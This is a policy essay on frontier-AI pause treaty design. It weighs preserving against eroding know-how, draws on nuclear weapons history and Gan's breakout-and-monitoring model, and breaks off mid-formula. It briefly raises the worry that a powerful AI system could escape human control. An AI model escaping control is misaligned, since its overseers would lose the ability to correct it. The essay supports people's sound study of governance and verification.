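# Preserving or eroding frontier AI skills under an international pause: the choice in treaty design

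## What a pause treaty must decide about AI know-how

An international pause on frontier AI is an agreement among governments to halt or cap the training of AI systems more capable than a set level. It would leave in place the people who know how to train such systems, the organisations they work in, and the AI models that already do part of the work. Treaty drafters therefore have to decide, separately from any limits on machines, whether the people and teams who could restart training should stay in practice.

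Training gives an AI model its abilities. Engineers feed a neural network enormous amounts of text and other data, and software adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts the data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Frontier training does this at the largest scale and with the best current methods. It takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and people who know what to do when a run goes wrong. Papers and code record some of what these people know. The rest is tacit knowledge, the skills of individuals and teams that newcomers learn through practice.

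Nobody can measure a model's capability before it is trained, so drafters usually limit something they can count. A compute cap forbids training runs that use more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that chips perform. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that inspectors could enforce such a cap because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier run needs thousands of them. They concede that a run of the same size yields a more capable model each year because algorithms and data keep improving. A cap also does not directly limit know-how.

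### Breakout time

The practice of judging a treaty by how long cheating would take comes from nuclear arms control. In the 2015 Iran deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the United States and its partners sought to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. American officials put it at two to three months before the deal and wanted at least a year, so that inspectors would have time to notice and governments would have time to respond. The deal achieved this by limiting things inspectors could measure, chiefly centrifuges, the level of enrichment and the stockpile of enriched uranium. Iran's engineers kept their knowledge, and the deal let them do some research on better centrifuges. The United States withdrew in May 2018, a little over two years after the limits took effect.

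For AI, a breakout is a party's attempt, secret or open, to build the forbidden capability while the pause is in force. Breakout time runs from the decision to break out until the party reaches that capability, and the response window is the part of that time in which others can detect the attempt and act. Estimates of AI breakout time depend on chips and algorithms, as nuclear estimates depend on centrifuges and uranium, but they also depend on the skill of the staff. A government with hidden chips but nobody who has managed a large training run in eight years should need longer than one with the same chips and a team with recent experience. How much longer depends on how far such skills fade, which is uncertain. If the difference is large, a treaty could lengthen breakout time by limiting skill, as the Iran deal did by limiting centrifuges.

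### Stewardship and engineered decay

One option is stewardship, a treaty design that has all sides maintain their latent capability through practice within agreed limits. Latent capability is the unused ability to resume frontier development. Teams might, for example, keep training models below the cap or do safety research on existing ones while the other parties observe. The aim is that no party gains much by breaking the pause, because the others could resume too, and that people with experience of frontier development carry out any restart.

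The main fear behind stewardship is that parties would lose skills unevenly. Honest parties would let their teams scatter while a covert project, a hidden programme with undeclared chips or staff, kept its own people in practice. On discovering it, the others would have to rush reconstitution, the rebuilding of a capability they had let lapse.

The opposite approach is engineered decay, in which the treaty deliberately lets frontier skills and organisations lapse to lengthen breakout time. Governments would break up or convert the training teams, restrict the research that keeps their skills current, and let the supply of trained newcomers run out. The main fear is that a practised team with access to chips could quickly violate the treaty, and that its members would have a professional interest in starting again.

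Stewardship accepts a shorter breakout time and relies on the other parties being able to respond, while engineered decay lengthens breakout time but sacrifices some of that ability. Which looks better depends partly on what the drafter thinks the pause is for. If the worry is that a rival will gain a decisive lead, being able to match the rival matters a good deal. If the worry is that a sufficiently powerful system would escape control no matter who built it, a second party racing to build one is no remedy, and extra months before the first attempt succeeds matter more.

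### Three proposals, none of them pure

Three published plans make these options more concrete. All are intended to allow more time to make advanced AI safe, and none is presented as pure stewardship (preserving skills) or pure engineered decay (deliberately eroding them). Their effects on skills must largely be inferred from their other provisions.

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has the strictest numerical limits. MIRI is a non-profit that thinks AI built with current methods could well cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues want governments to postpone artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely. The United States and China would lead as the first members of an Executive Council. They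 would offer other states benefits for joining, such as access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions on those that still refused.

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ceiling is low enough to rule out models that the draft's authors class as only near-frontier. They cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 operations for R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips from 2022) would have to be kept at a monitored site.

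If an H100 sustains roughly 5 × 10^14 operations a second, about half its rated speed at 16-bit precision, a thousand of them would reach 10^24 operations in a little over three weeks. Sixteen would need about four years, though they would cross the 10^22 threshold in about two weeks. The chip limit therefore mainly constrains large runs, and small violations of the monitoring rule would remain possible.

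The proposed agreement would also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could go on using existing AI. The effect on skills looks close to engineered decay, since a generation of engineers would pass without working on a frontier training run, and the research that might keep them current would be off limits. But the stated purpose of the research limits is to stop AI advancing and to protect verification. Loss of skill would be a side effect, and perhaps an unwelcome one if the coalition later decided that superintelligence was safe to build.

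They also wrote before the latest models came out. They thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. By July 2026, leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. A halt today that kept current models in use would therefore also keep some of the know-how in use, whatever happened to the engineers.

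Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Around the end of the 2020s, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down 98.5% of the existing ones, by the group's estimate. All of these chips go into data centres that each side's auditors can inspect.

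Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek then go on training models under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate and time. In the mid-2030s the governments hold the ceiling at about the level of top human experts. AIs of that level, confined to guarded data centres, spend the following years on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Around 2040, once everyone is very sure that this work has succeeded, governments give aligned AIs certain powers, including control of nuclear weapons, and the climb to superintelligence begins soon after. Alexander treats that last date as a narrative convenience and would wait until 2100 if the AIs advised it.

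Plan A is the closest of the three plans to stewardship. Human teams train frontier systems legally, where their rivals can observe them, for years before the pause begins. After that, the AIs hold much of the skill. A system that matches the best human experts presumably knows how to build its successor about as well as they do, and it does not retire or forget, so a treaty meant to let know-how decay would have to deal with the models as well as the staff. Plan A is meant to preserve know-how, since those models are supposed to do the work of solving alignment.

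Alexander's case against a very long pause also bears on know-how. He sees the collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of going slowly. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted some decades before lapsing in 2026, and by his count the Iran deal barely lasted two years. Another risk comes from the 1.5% of chips that inspectors never find. The AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, a kind of breakout time much longer than Iran's. Chips and algorithms also improve, until a dangerous training run might fit on hardware modest enough to hide. Astral Codex Ten does not extend the argument to skills, but it seems to follow that if a pact may well collapse within a couple of decades, each party has to consider how skilled its own people would still be when that happens.

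The team behind Plan A also describes Plan S, which it regards as the most promising alternative: a nearly complete pause of unspecified length. All major nations ban AI research, and the subject becomes roughly as disreputable in computer science as human cloning is in biology, so anyone able to get a good job in the ordinary technology industry stays away from it. Progress slows at least tenfold. Of the three, this comes closest to engineered decay, because a taboo deters recruits as well as stopping projects. The goal is still slow progress, and a longer breakout time is a by-product. Plan S has a weakness that Plan A largely avoids. A covert project that would matter little alongside huge, legal, monitored AI systems could matter a great deal in a world that has given up such systems.

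### Where things stand in late 2026

No pause treaty exists, and the two governments that would have to lead one are discussing much smaller measures. The people who proposed Plan A put the chance of it or something like it happening at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast interview about the plan.

Pressure to slow frontier AI development has come largely from inside the companies. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI firms published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatories at first and 1,324 when Simon Willison wrote about it a few days later. They included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wanted Washington to back work with other countries on the means, both technical and institutional, of controlling how fast automated AI development advances, but they did not ask for a pause.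 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials and that his company had helped shape the statement's language. The signatories are more or less the people whose skills a treaty would have to deal with, yet the statement does not address what they would do during a pause.

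Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the letter within a week and called for mandatory rules (Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). In September, Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown, and Altman also scaled back his company's development (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Amodei warned in the same announcement that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

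Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. Both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but the summit brought no major breakthroughs (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using Trump's preferred name for AI. It remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

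Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On civilian development, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

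None of these announced outcomes includes a pause, and none deals with research staff or their skills. American policy bears on the question only indirectly, through hardware. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne quotes Bessent's view that American labs must keep their technological lead, which is hard to reconcile with stewardship, since stewardship would hold both sides level. China may see stewardship differently. The AI Futures Project thinks Beijing would accept Plan A partly because China is behind and an enforced tie would suit it.

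## Which know-how fades during a pause and which survives

The know-how behind a frontier model is held by people, by organisations and in files, and a pause would affect each differently. People lose skills they don't practise, but files last, and by late 2026 the most valuable files include AI models that can do part of the research themselves. A treaty that stopped the work would erode human skill but leave most of the other know-how intact, unless governments also deleted it or controlled access to it.

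A drafter could sort the know-how into six stores. One of them, the AI research agent, is a model with software that lets it write code, run experiments and carry out long tasks. The speeds in the table are inferred, mostly from the history of nuclear weapons, because nobody has yet stopped frontier AI training for years and then tried to restart it.

| Store of know-how | What makes it fade | How fast | What a treaty could do |
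|---|---|---|---|
| Individual skill | Lack of practice, retirement, no newcomers to teach | Partly within a few years, wholly only after a generation or more | Restrict jobs and projects, though nobody can order people to forget |
| Team routines | Members leave for other work | Months to a few years after a team splits up | Break teams up or keep them together |
| Internal code and experiment logs | Their authors leave, and chips and software change | Over years, and only in usefulness | Order deletion or lock them away, with hidden copies as the main gap |
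| Published papers | Almost nothing | They last | Restrict new papers only |
| Model weights | Nothing, while someone keeps a copy | They last | Order deletion of private weights, but not recall released ones |
| AI research agents | Loss of their weights or of the chips they run on | They last | Limit access, permitted tasks and chips |

### Could a long halt uninvent the atomic bomb?

The most detailed argument that a halt can erase know-how concerns nuclear weapons. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published it in 1995, and it was reprinted almost unchanged in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They distinguish tacit knowledge from explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy. Much of the explicit knowledge about bombs is public and will stay so. But if all design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the tacit knowledge might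 be lost when the last people who had it died. Anyone who wanted a bomb after that would in a sense have to invent it again, and MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason in principle why that should be easier than it was the first time.

In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who went on to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the atomic bomb. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. Most of the unexpected work was practical. Staff had to learn to cast high explosive without cracks or bubbles, to set off many detonators at almost the same instant, and to handle plutonium, a metal that nobody had worked with before.

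The authors also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s American designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines of code, yet they called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25% of it. They relied on judgement to decide which approximations to trust, or whether a scratch on a component mattered. One designer tried and failed to put this judgement into a classified textbook. Interviewees said that a recruit with the right physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, and one put the number of good designers in the country at about fifty.

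Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to claim that weapons work depends on practice. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. They admit that most of their interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, so the testimony may not apply to simpler ones.

The record of later builders does not depend on anyone's testimony about their own importance:

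- **The Soviet Union** had a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Copying it still took four years, slightly longer than the original project, though the effort included building a plutonium industry from nothing.
- **Britain** had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. The copy took five years and ended up as a different design. Each person had seen only part of the work, and nobody knew, for instance, how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not attack.
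- **Livermore**, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to Los Alamos's data and diagrams. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed embarrassingly, partly because it had chosen to try a new kind of design.
- **Iraq** bought much of the equipment it needed from Western companies, and its designers had relevant computer programs. It still had no working weapon by 1991, and a shortage of skilled staff was one of the main reasons.

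All of this supports the claim that plans do not transfer skill. It is weaker evidence of how much delay the missing skill causes, because most of these countries also had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, written for the CIA's in-house journal in 2013, concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably would not stop a secret programme, but would cause more early failures, raise costs and delay completion.

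Missing know-how sometimes causes only a short delay. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes how Iran's first centrifuges kept breaking apart for no obvious reason. Engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and that the traces of sweat they left unbalanced rotors turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. A practised team would have known to wear gloves. Iran lost some centrifuges and, by Carrigan's estimate, probably weeks of work.

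American designers also went through a short halt in nuclear testing, which lasted about three years from 1958 while design work continued. Older staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that colleagues came to trust the simulations more during those years, especially as experienced people left. When testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how much ageing affected a key ingredient of their weapons. The designers could still design a bomb after the halt, but they had become worse at noticing when their models were wrong.

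MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that uninvention would be incomplete. Later builders would know that a bomb is possible, which would spare them much doubt and many dead ends. They could learn related skills in nuclear power plants or in industries that use shaped explosives. A group that wanted only a crude device might not need to follow the elaborate path that governments took. In their 1995 newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi say that nothing they found rules out people building a crude device fairly quickly if they are willing to take short cuts. They therefore want control of nuclear materials to continue alongside any loss of skill, and they think states would also need to see their interests differently. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues more broadly that a state that wants disarmament to last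 has to dismantle the institutions, materials and competencies of the weapons complex, which includes eroding tacit knowledge.

### Three physicists and a library

Thirty years earlier, Livermore had approached the problem from the other side. In May 1964 it assigned physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources. It called the exercise the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next state that might acquire a bomb. The organisers' *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) puts the total effort at three person-years over about two and a half years. Two recent PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, worked on it half-time. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

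They had the open literature, computer time and technical support, but they could not talk to the weapons designers who worked nearby. They submitted every question in writing to a committee that stood in for the imaginary country's laboratories, so that nobody could give away an answer by reacting to the question.

The physicists chose a plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the metal until a chain reaction starts. They thought this type harder and more interesting than the one dropped on Hiroshima. They finished the design in December 1966. After their last briefing, a Livermore weapons designer told them the device would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the project. The device was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck.

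Dobson later said that the group's big advantage over the wartime scientists was that "we knew it could work" (Nautilus, *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, 2026). This advantage is the first of the limits that MacKenzie and Spinardi concede, and the experiment gives some idea of how much it matters. Three newcomers working part-time took about as long as a doctorate to solve a problem that had occupied some of the best physicists in the world.

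They were strong newcomers, though. The report's editor, James Frank, placed them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. The exercise also left out much of what had troubled the Soviet and British teams. Livermore's senior staff stood in for the experimenters, and nobody had to machine plutonium or assemble a finished weapon. *Weekly Document 8* (2012), a post on a nuclear-history blog, also notes that much more work is needed to turn a paper design into a bomb. Livermore's cost estimate assumed a $60 million plutonium plant and several hundred people to run it. The designers saw no way to develop a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

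The experiment and the uninvention argument therefore conflict less than they seem to. Capable people can recover the design of a first-generation weapon from published science with fairly little effort. The practical skills needed to build one are harder to recover, and the Nth Country Experiment did not test whether people could do so.

### What carries over to AI

Building an AI model takes much less of the manual craft that slowed the bomb-makers. The recipe is mostly software, which can run again on another cluster. Some physical skill is still needed, chiefly to keep thousands of chips working together, but no one has to learn to cast metal. In this respect, building a model looks more like designing a bomb, the half of the problem that the three physicists solved.

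The time scales also differ. MacKenzie and Spinardi's two generations are long enough for everyone with experience to retire or die. A twenty-year pause would erode skill without ending it, since an engineer who was 30 at the start would be 50 at the end, rusty but available to teach others. A pause might also slow the loss in one respect. At present, a researcher who takes two years off falls behind because everyone else keeps moving. Under a treaty that also restricted research, the field would move much less, and what the researcher remembered would stay closer to the state of the art.

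People would probably lose experience of large-scale training first. Some faults appear only when a run uses thousands of chips for weeks, and a compute cap would forbid those runs. Smaller-scale practice would survive, because the MIRI draft leaves small runs unregulated and these are enough for students to learn how training works. Companies that run large data centres for other purposes would keep some of the engineering skill alive, much as the nuclear power industry preserves some of the skills needed for weapons.

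Team knowledge is more fragile. The British group is the best example, since its members together had all the experience Britain could gather and still found gaps in what they knew. If a frontier laboratory split up, its former staff would each remember their own part of the system, but fewer would remember how the parts fitted together or why the team had rejected the alternatives.

### Code, logs and the cost of repeating a run

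Laboratories write down much of what their teams know. Training code records thousands of choices, and logs show the results of earlier experiments, including failures that were never published. A team restarting after a pause may find the logs of failed experiments more useful than published papers, because the logs help it avoid using chips on ideas that have already failed.

In April 2025 OpenAI released a discussion about training GPT-4.5 in which the researcher Alex Paino guessed that as few as five to ten people could retrain GPT-4, the company's 2023 flagship, from scratch. He was assuming current staff with all of OpenAI's later code and systems, so the estimate does not apply to outsiders or to a team that has been idle for ten years. It does show how quickly know-how can move from people into tools, since two years after GPT-4 appeared, OpenAI's tools handled most of what had once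 needed a large organisation.

Skill stops depending on practice once it is built into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the laboratory method for copying DNA. In its early years, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Later, anyone could buy a machine that did it.

Old code may not stay useful for ever. Software written for one generation of chips needs work before it runs well on the next, and the person who knew why a strange setting was there may have left. MacKenzie and Spinardi likewise found that written specifications in weapons production always left gaps that experienced workers had to fill. An archive would probably lose some of its value over a decade, though much less than a dispersed team would. It would lose even less if AI agents can work out what the code does.

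A treaty could order companies to delete these files or have inspectors hold them under seal. Either would be hard to complete, because one employee with a storage drive can keep a copy and a government can keep many. Published papers are even harder to control because thousands of people already have copies, so a treaty could at most restrict new work, as the MIRI draft proposes.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. If Kaplan is right, know-how deserves at least as much attention from treaty drafters as hardware. But his finding is less encouraging for a treaty designed to erode know-how, because methods are among the easiest kinds to store. Many amount to a change in the training code and a paragraph that explains it, so a covert project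 that kept its code would keep them, however long its engineers had been away.

### Models that know how to do research

Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of the last two stores in the table, because a warhead cannot help people design its successor the way an AI model can.

Weights preserve know-how even though they do not record how the developer trained the model. A covert project that held them could continue training the model without paying for the original run. It could also train a second model on the first one's answers, a shortcut called distillation, and get close to the first model for much less money. It could also use the model to do research.

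The best public figures on that last use come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. In October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed about three-quarters of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. In September, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that agents were putting in about three workdays for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation. OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work.

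The 79% is the most awkward of these numbers for a pause. People learn to watch a large run and spot trouble through practice and would lose the skill without it, but this is also among the things agents already do best. The tasks were short and took place inside a company full of experts, and a novel failure in week five of an enormous run is presumably harder. Still, this part of the know-how no longer depends wholly on people staying in practice.

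The agents' success rate doubled in the seven months since March, so the amount of know-how stored in models during a pause depends heavily on when the pause begins. Each month of delay leaves more of it in files that do not degrade.

Iraq's experience is a reason for caution, because it had bought the machines and still lacked people who could use them well. A government with a strong model and no experienced staff might find that its agents make good progress on ordinary tasks but get stuck on harder ones, where somebody has to decide what to try next. Unlike a vacuum furnace, an agent can explain its work and answer questions, so the skills gap is probably smaller than Iraq's was. It would shrink further with each generation of models that developers trained before the halt.

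### Destroying the strongest models

If models hold a growing part of the know-how, a treaty could remove some of it by deleting them. A proposal published shortly before the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026 takes this position. It would set the permitted level of AI by breakout time, so that even a skilled and well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from that level to a dangerous system, meaning one that can improve itself without human help or can help people carry out biological attacks. The estimate could easily be wrong, so the two to three years include a margin meant to give confidence of at least one real year.

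The argument for deleting model weights is that a strong model speeds up work on its successor, whereas enriched uranium does not make the next batch easier to enrich. The last fifth of the distance to a dangerous system would therefore take less time than the fifth before it, so even a harmless model may be too close to a dangerous one. The author thought full self-improvement was one to two years away and that OpenAI's GPT-6, though not capable of it, would bring it a good deal closer. On that basis, the author suggested, as a gut instinct, destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

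Deletion would also limit distillation. The leading American companies keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, so rivals who learn from those models would have no newer ones to learn from. Under the proposal, the limit could also be raised or lowered. If someone leaked a much more efficient training method, the body overseeing the pause could order the deletion of the best remaining models to regain the time lost to the leak.

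Deleting trained models has two problems, apart from the difficulty of persuading companies to destroy assets their businesses depend on. First, a laboratory that still had its code, its data and enough chips could train the model again, perhaps with a small team. Deletion therefore delays a laboratory only if a compute cap also blocks retraining, and the delay is longer if the code and logs are deleted too. Second, deletion would destroy the systems that Plan A relies on for alignment research, a serious loss for anyone who expects AI to do most of that work.

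Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, also limit what deletion can achieve. In September the author estimated that the best of them were six to eight months behind the leading private models. Nobody can recall weights that people all over the world have already copied, so deletion can set a cheater back only as far as the strongest open model. The six to eight months reflect the pace of companies with enormous computing resources, and a small covert project would take longer to make the same progress. But each new open release reduces the benefit of deletion, so a treaty that meant to use it would need to stop such releases before open models caught up with whatever it planned to destroy.

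Under the proposal, a powerful open release would lead to a cut in the computing power that any one party may hold. That would slow further training and limit the number of agents a covert project could run, but it would not keep the model out of use. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored sites, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. A model with a trillion weights needs about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring could therefore run a very large open model, though not thousands of copies at once.

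## How to calculate breakout time when skills fade and computing power grows

A treaty drafter who hopes to gain time by letting skills fade has to weigh that benefit against anything that makes cheating easier as the pause goes on, especially growing computing power. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates how much time a country would have to respond to a secret breakout and how that time changes during the pause. The model has no term for human skill, but its formulas are simple enough to add one.

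Gan's pause begins at a milestone that forecasters call the Automated Coder, when AI can do machine-learning engineering without people. Gan scores capability from 0 at that point to 1 for a system that outperforms human scientists in every field, and a laboratory at full speed takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1. One country leads another by six months. Several of these inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post on domestic regulation. It puts America's lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Gan treats the figures as a scenario, since nobody has measured them.

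### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Suppose the leader stops and the follower carries on. The follower advances partly through its own research, at a speed a, and partly through diffusion, which means picking up the leader's methods or training on its models' answers. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. It works fast while the gap is wide and fades as the follower draws near, until only the follower's own research is left to cover the last stretch. The follower draws level after T months:

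T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + u), where u = δG/a

G is the gap on the day the leader stops, and u is the ratio of the speed of diffusion to the speed of the follower's own research on that day. If u is close to zero, the catch-up time T is about the same as the original lead. The more the follower has relied on copying, the longer a halted leader stays ahead. If catching up takes 12 months, twice the six-month lead, u is about 3.9, so diffusion supplied about 80% of the follower's progress. In Gan's full version, in which stronger models also speed up research, the share is 81%.

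Such a large share makes a plan to erode skill less effective, because fading skill would mainly slow the follower's own research. In Gan's simulations, cutting that research speed by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, while halving the diffusion rate lengthens it to 14.9. By the formula above, even halving the research speed would give only about 16 months. A team out of practice might also be worse at using what it copied, which would lengthen these times.

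### Why the time shrinks while both sides comply

If both countries stop, the gap between them stays fixed, but new chips keep arriving. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much research compute doubles the pace of research. Research capacity then doubles every year, which gives a monthly growth rate γ of ln 2/12, or nearly 6%. A follower that breaks out later therefore has more capacity to close the same gap. Catching up takes 12 months if it breaks out at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it breaks out at month 12, and 5.74 months if it breaks out at month 24.

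The gap between the two countries' best models would not change in that time. Yet a rule requiring inspectors to detect cheating within ten months would be adequate on the first day and too slow a year later. The leader also needs time to restart its own programme, so Gan subtracts that time from the catch-up time to get the response window. In the main example, the restart time is zero.

### Enough monitoring to deter, cheap enough to accept

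In Gan's example, each government weighs four outcomes. Mutual compliance is worth 2.5 to each country, and a breakout that goes unanswered is worth 3.2 to the cheater. An open race is worth 1.0 to each, and standing still while the rival advances is worth 0.6. These numbers combine assumed values for survival and strategic control, the cost of development, and a chance of catastrophe that rises from 10% if neither country advances to 40% if both do.

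Monitoring turns up evidence of cheating at an average rate of m findings a month. If the response window is w months, the chance of catching a cheater in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheater caught in time ends up in the race and gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Complying yields 2.5, so for cheating to be no better than complying, m must be at least 0.383/w. The 0.383 is ln(2.2/1.5), where 2.2 is how much more a successful cheater gets than a country in a race, and 1.5 is how much more a compliant country gets.

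The cost of monitoring sets the upper bound on m. Each unit of m costs each country 27, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The upper and lower bounds are equal when the window is 6.89 months, the critical window. If the window is shorter, monitoring strong enough to deter costs the members more than the agreement is worth to them. In the main example, the follower's catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, the last date on which both sides would voluntarily keep the agreement.

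That date changes a lot with the inputs. A restart time of one month brings it forward to month 14.8, and a restart time of two months brings it forward to month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to month 31.8, too late for a breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart at month 36. If the cost doubles, the agreement cannot start.

Deterrence in this model also leaves a lot of risk. On the first day, the minimum monitoring would catch only 32% of cheaters in time, so a government that ignored the odds would have a 68% chance of success. Catching nine cheaters in ten would require about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate the two countries would pay for.

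Two of Gan's assumptions are open to question. One is that being overtaken is itself a decisive loss. In the same simulation, a leader that paused for the full 36 months while the follower cheated from the first day would still reach the top of the capability scale first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The other is the game's modest chance of catastrophe. Gan's simulation of the takeoff gives an 80% risk for a race and 2.3% for a completed 36-month pause. With those figures, a leader that caught a cheater early on would rather keep pausing than race. Its threat to restart would therefore not be credible for the first 6.1 months, and cooperation would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

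A treaty can also make cooperation last longer by making it worth more to each side. In what Gan calls matched safety research, both countries commit to the same safety programme, and inspectors verify it along with the pause. In the simulation, this cuts the risk of a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the value of compliance to each side from 2.5 to 2.6. The critical window then falls to 5.44 months, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. The follower could still catch up just as fast, but both countries would pay for more monitoring and be less tempted to cheat.

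### When the two sides are closely matched

Gan's main example has a follower that depends heavily on copying. A follower with the leader's compute and no need to copy, still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, so an agreement could not start unless monitoring became much cheaper. (Half the baseline cost would be low enough.)

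Between countries of equal capability, a cheater moves ahead at once. Gan therefore asks how long it would need to gain a decisive lead, defined as the progress that a full-speed programme makes in the first Δ months of the takeoff. For a breakout that begins d months into the pause, the answer is τ months:

τ = (1/γ) · ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) · e^(−γd)]

The term e^(γΔ) − 1 is the amount of research the lead requires, and the factor e^(−γd) shrinks it as the cheater's capacity grows. If Δ is 12 months and capacity doubles yearly, the formula reduces to 12 times the base-2 logarithm of 1 + 2^(−d/12). Breakout time is then 12 months at the start of the pause, 7.0 at month 12 and 3.9 at month 24. It drops below the critical 6.89 months at month 12.4, about half a year earlier than in the main example. If a six-month lead were decisive, cooperation would never be possible. If the cheater had to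 complete the whole 18-month takeoff, cooperation would last until month 22.8.

Stewardship would keep the parties roughly level, so this version of the model fits it best. This version is also the easiest to extend, because a cheater relies entirely on its own research capacity.

### Adding human skill

The extension that follows, with its numbers, is not in Gan's paper. Suppose that research capacity depends on the skill of the staff as well as on compute, and that skill halves every H months during the pause. The rate of loss is κ = ln 2/H. (Gan uses the same letter for something else.) After d months, the growth of compute has multiplied a cheater's capacity by e^(γd), and forgetting has multiplied it by e^(−κd). The formula changes only in its last exponent:

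τ = (1/γ) · ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) · e^(−(γ−κ)d)]

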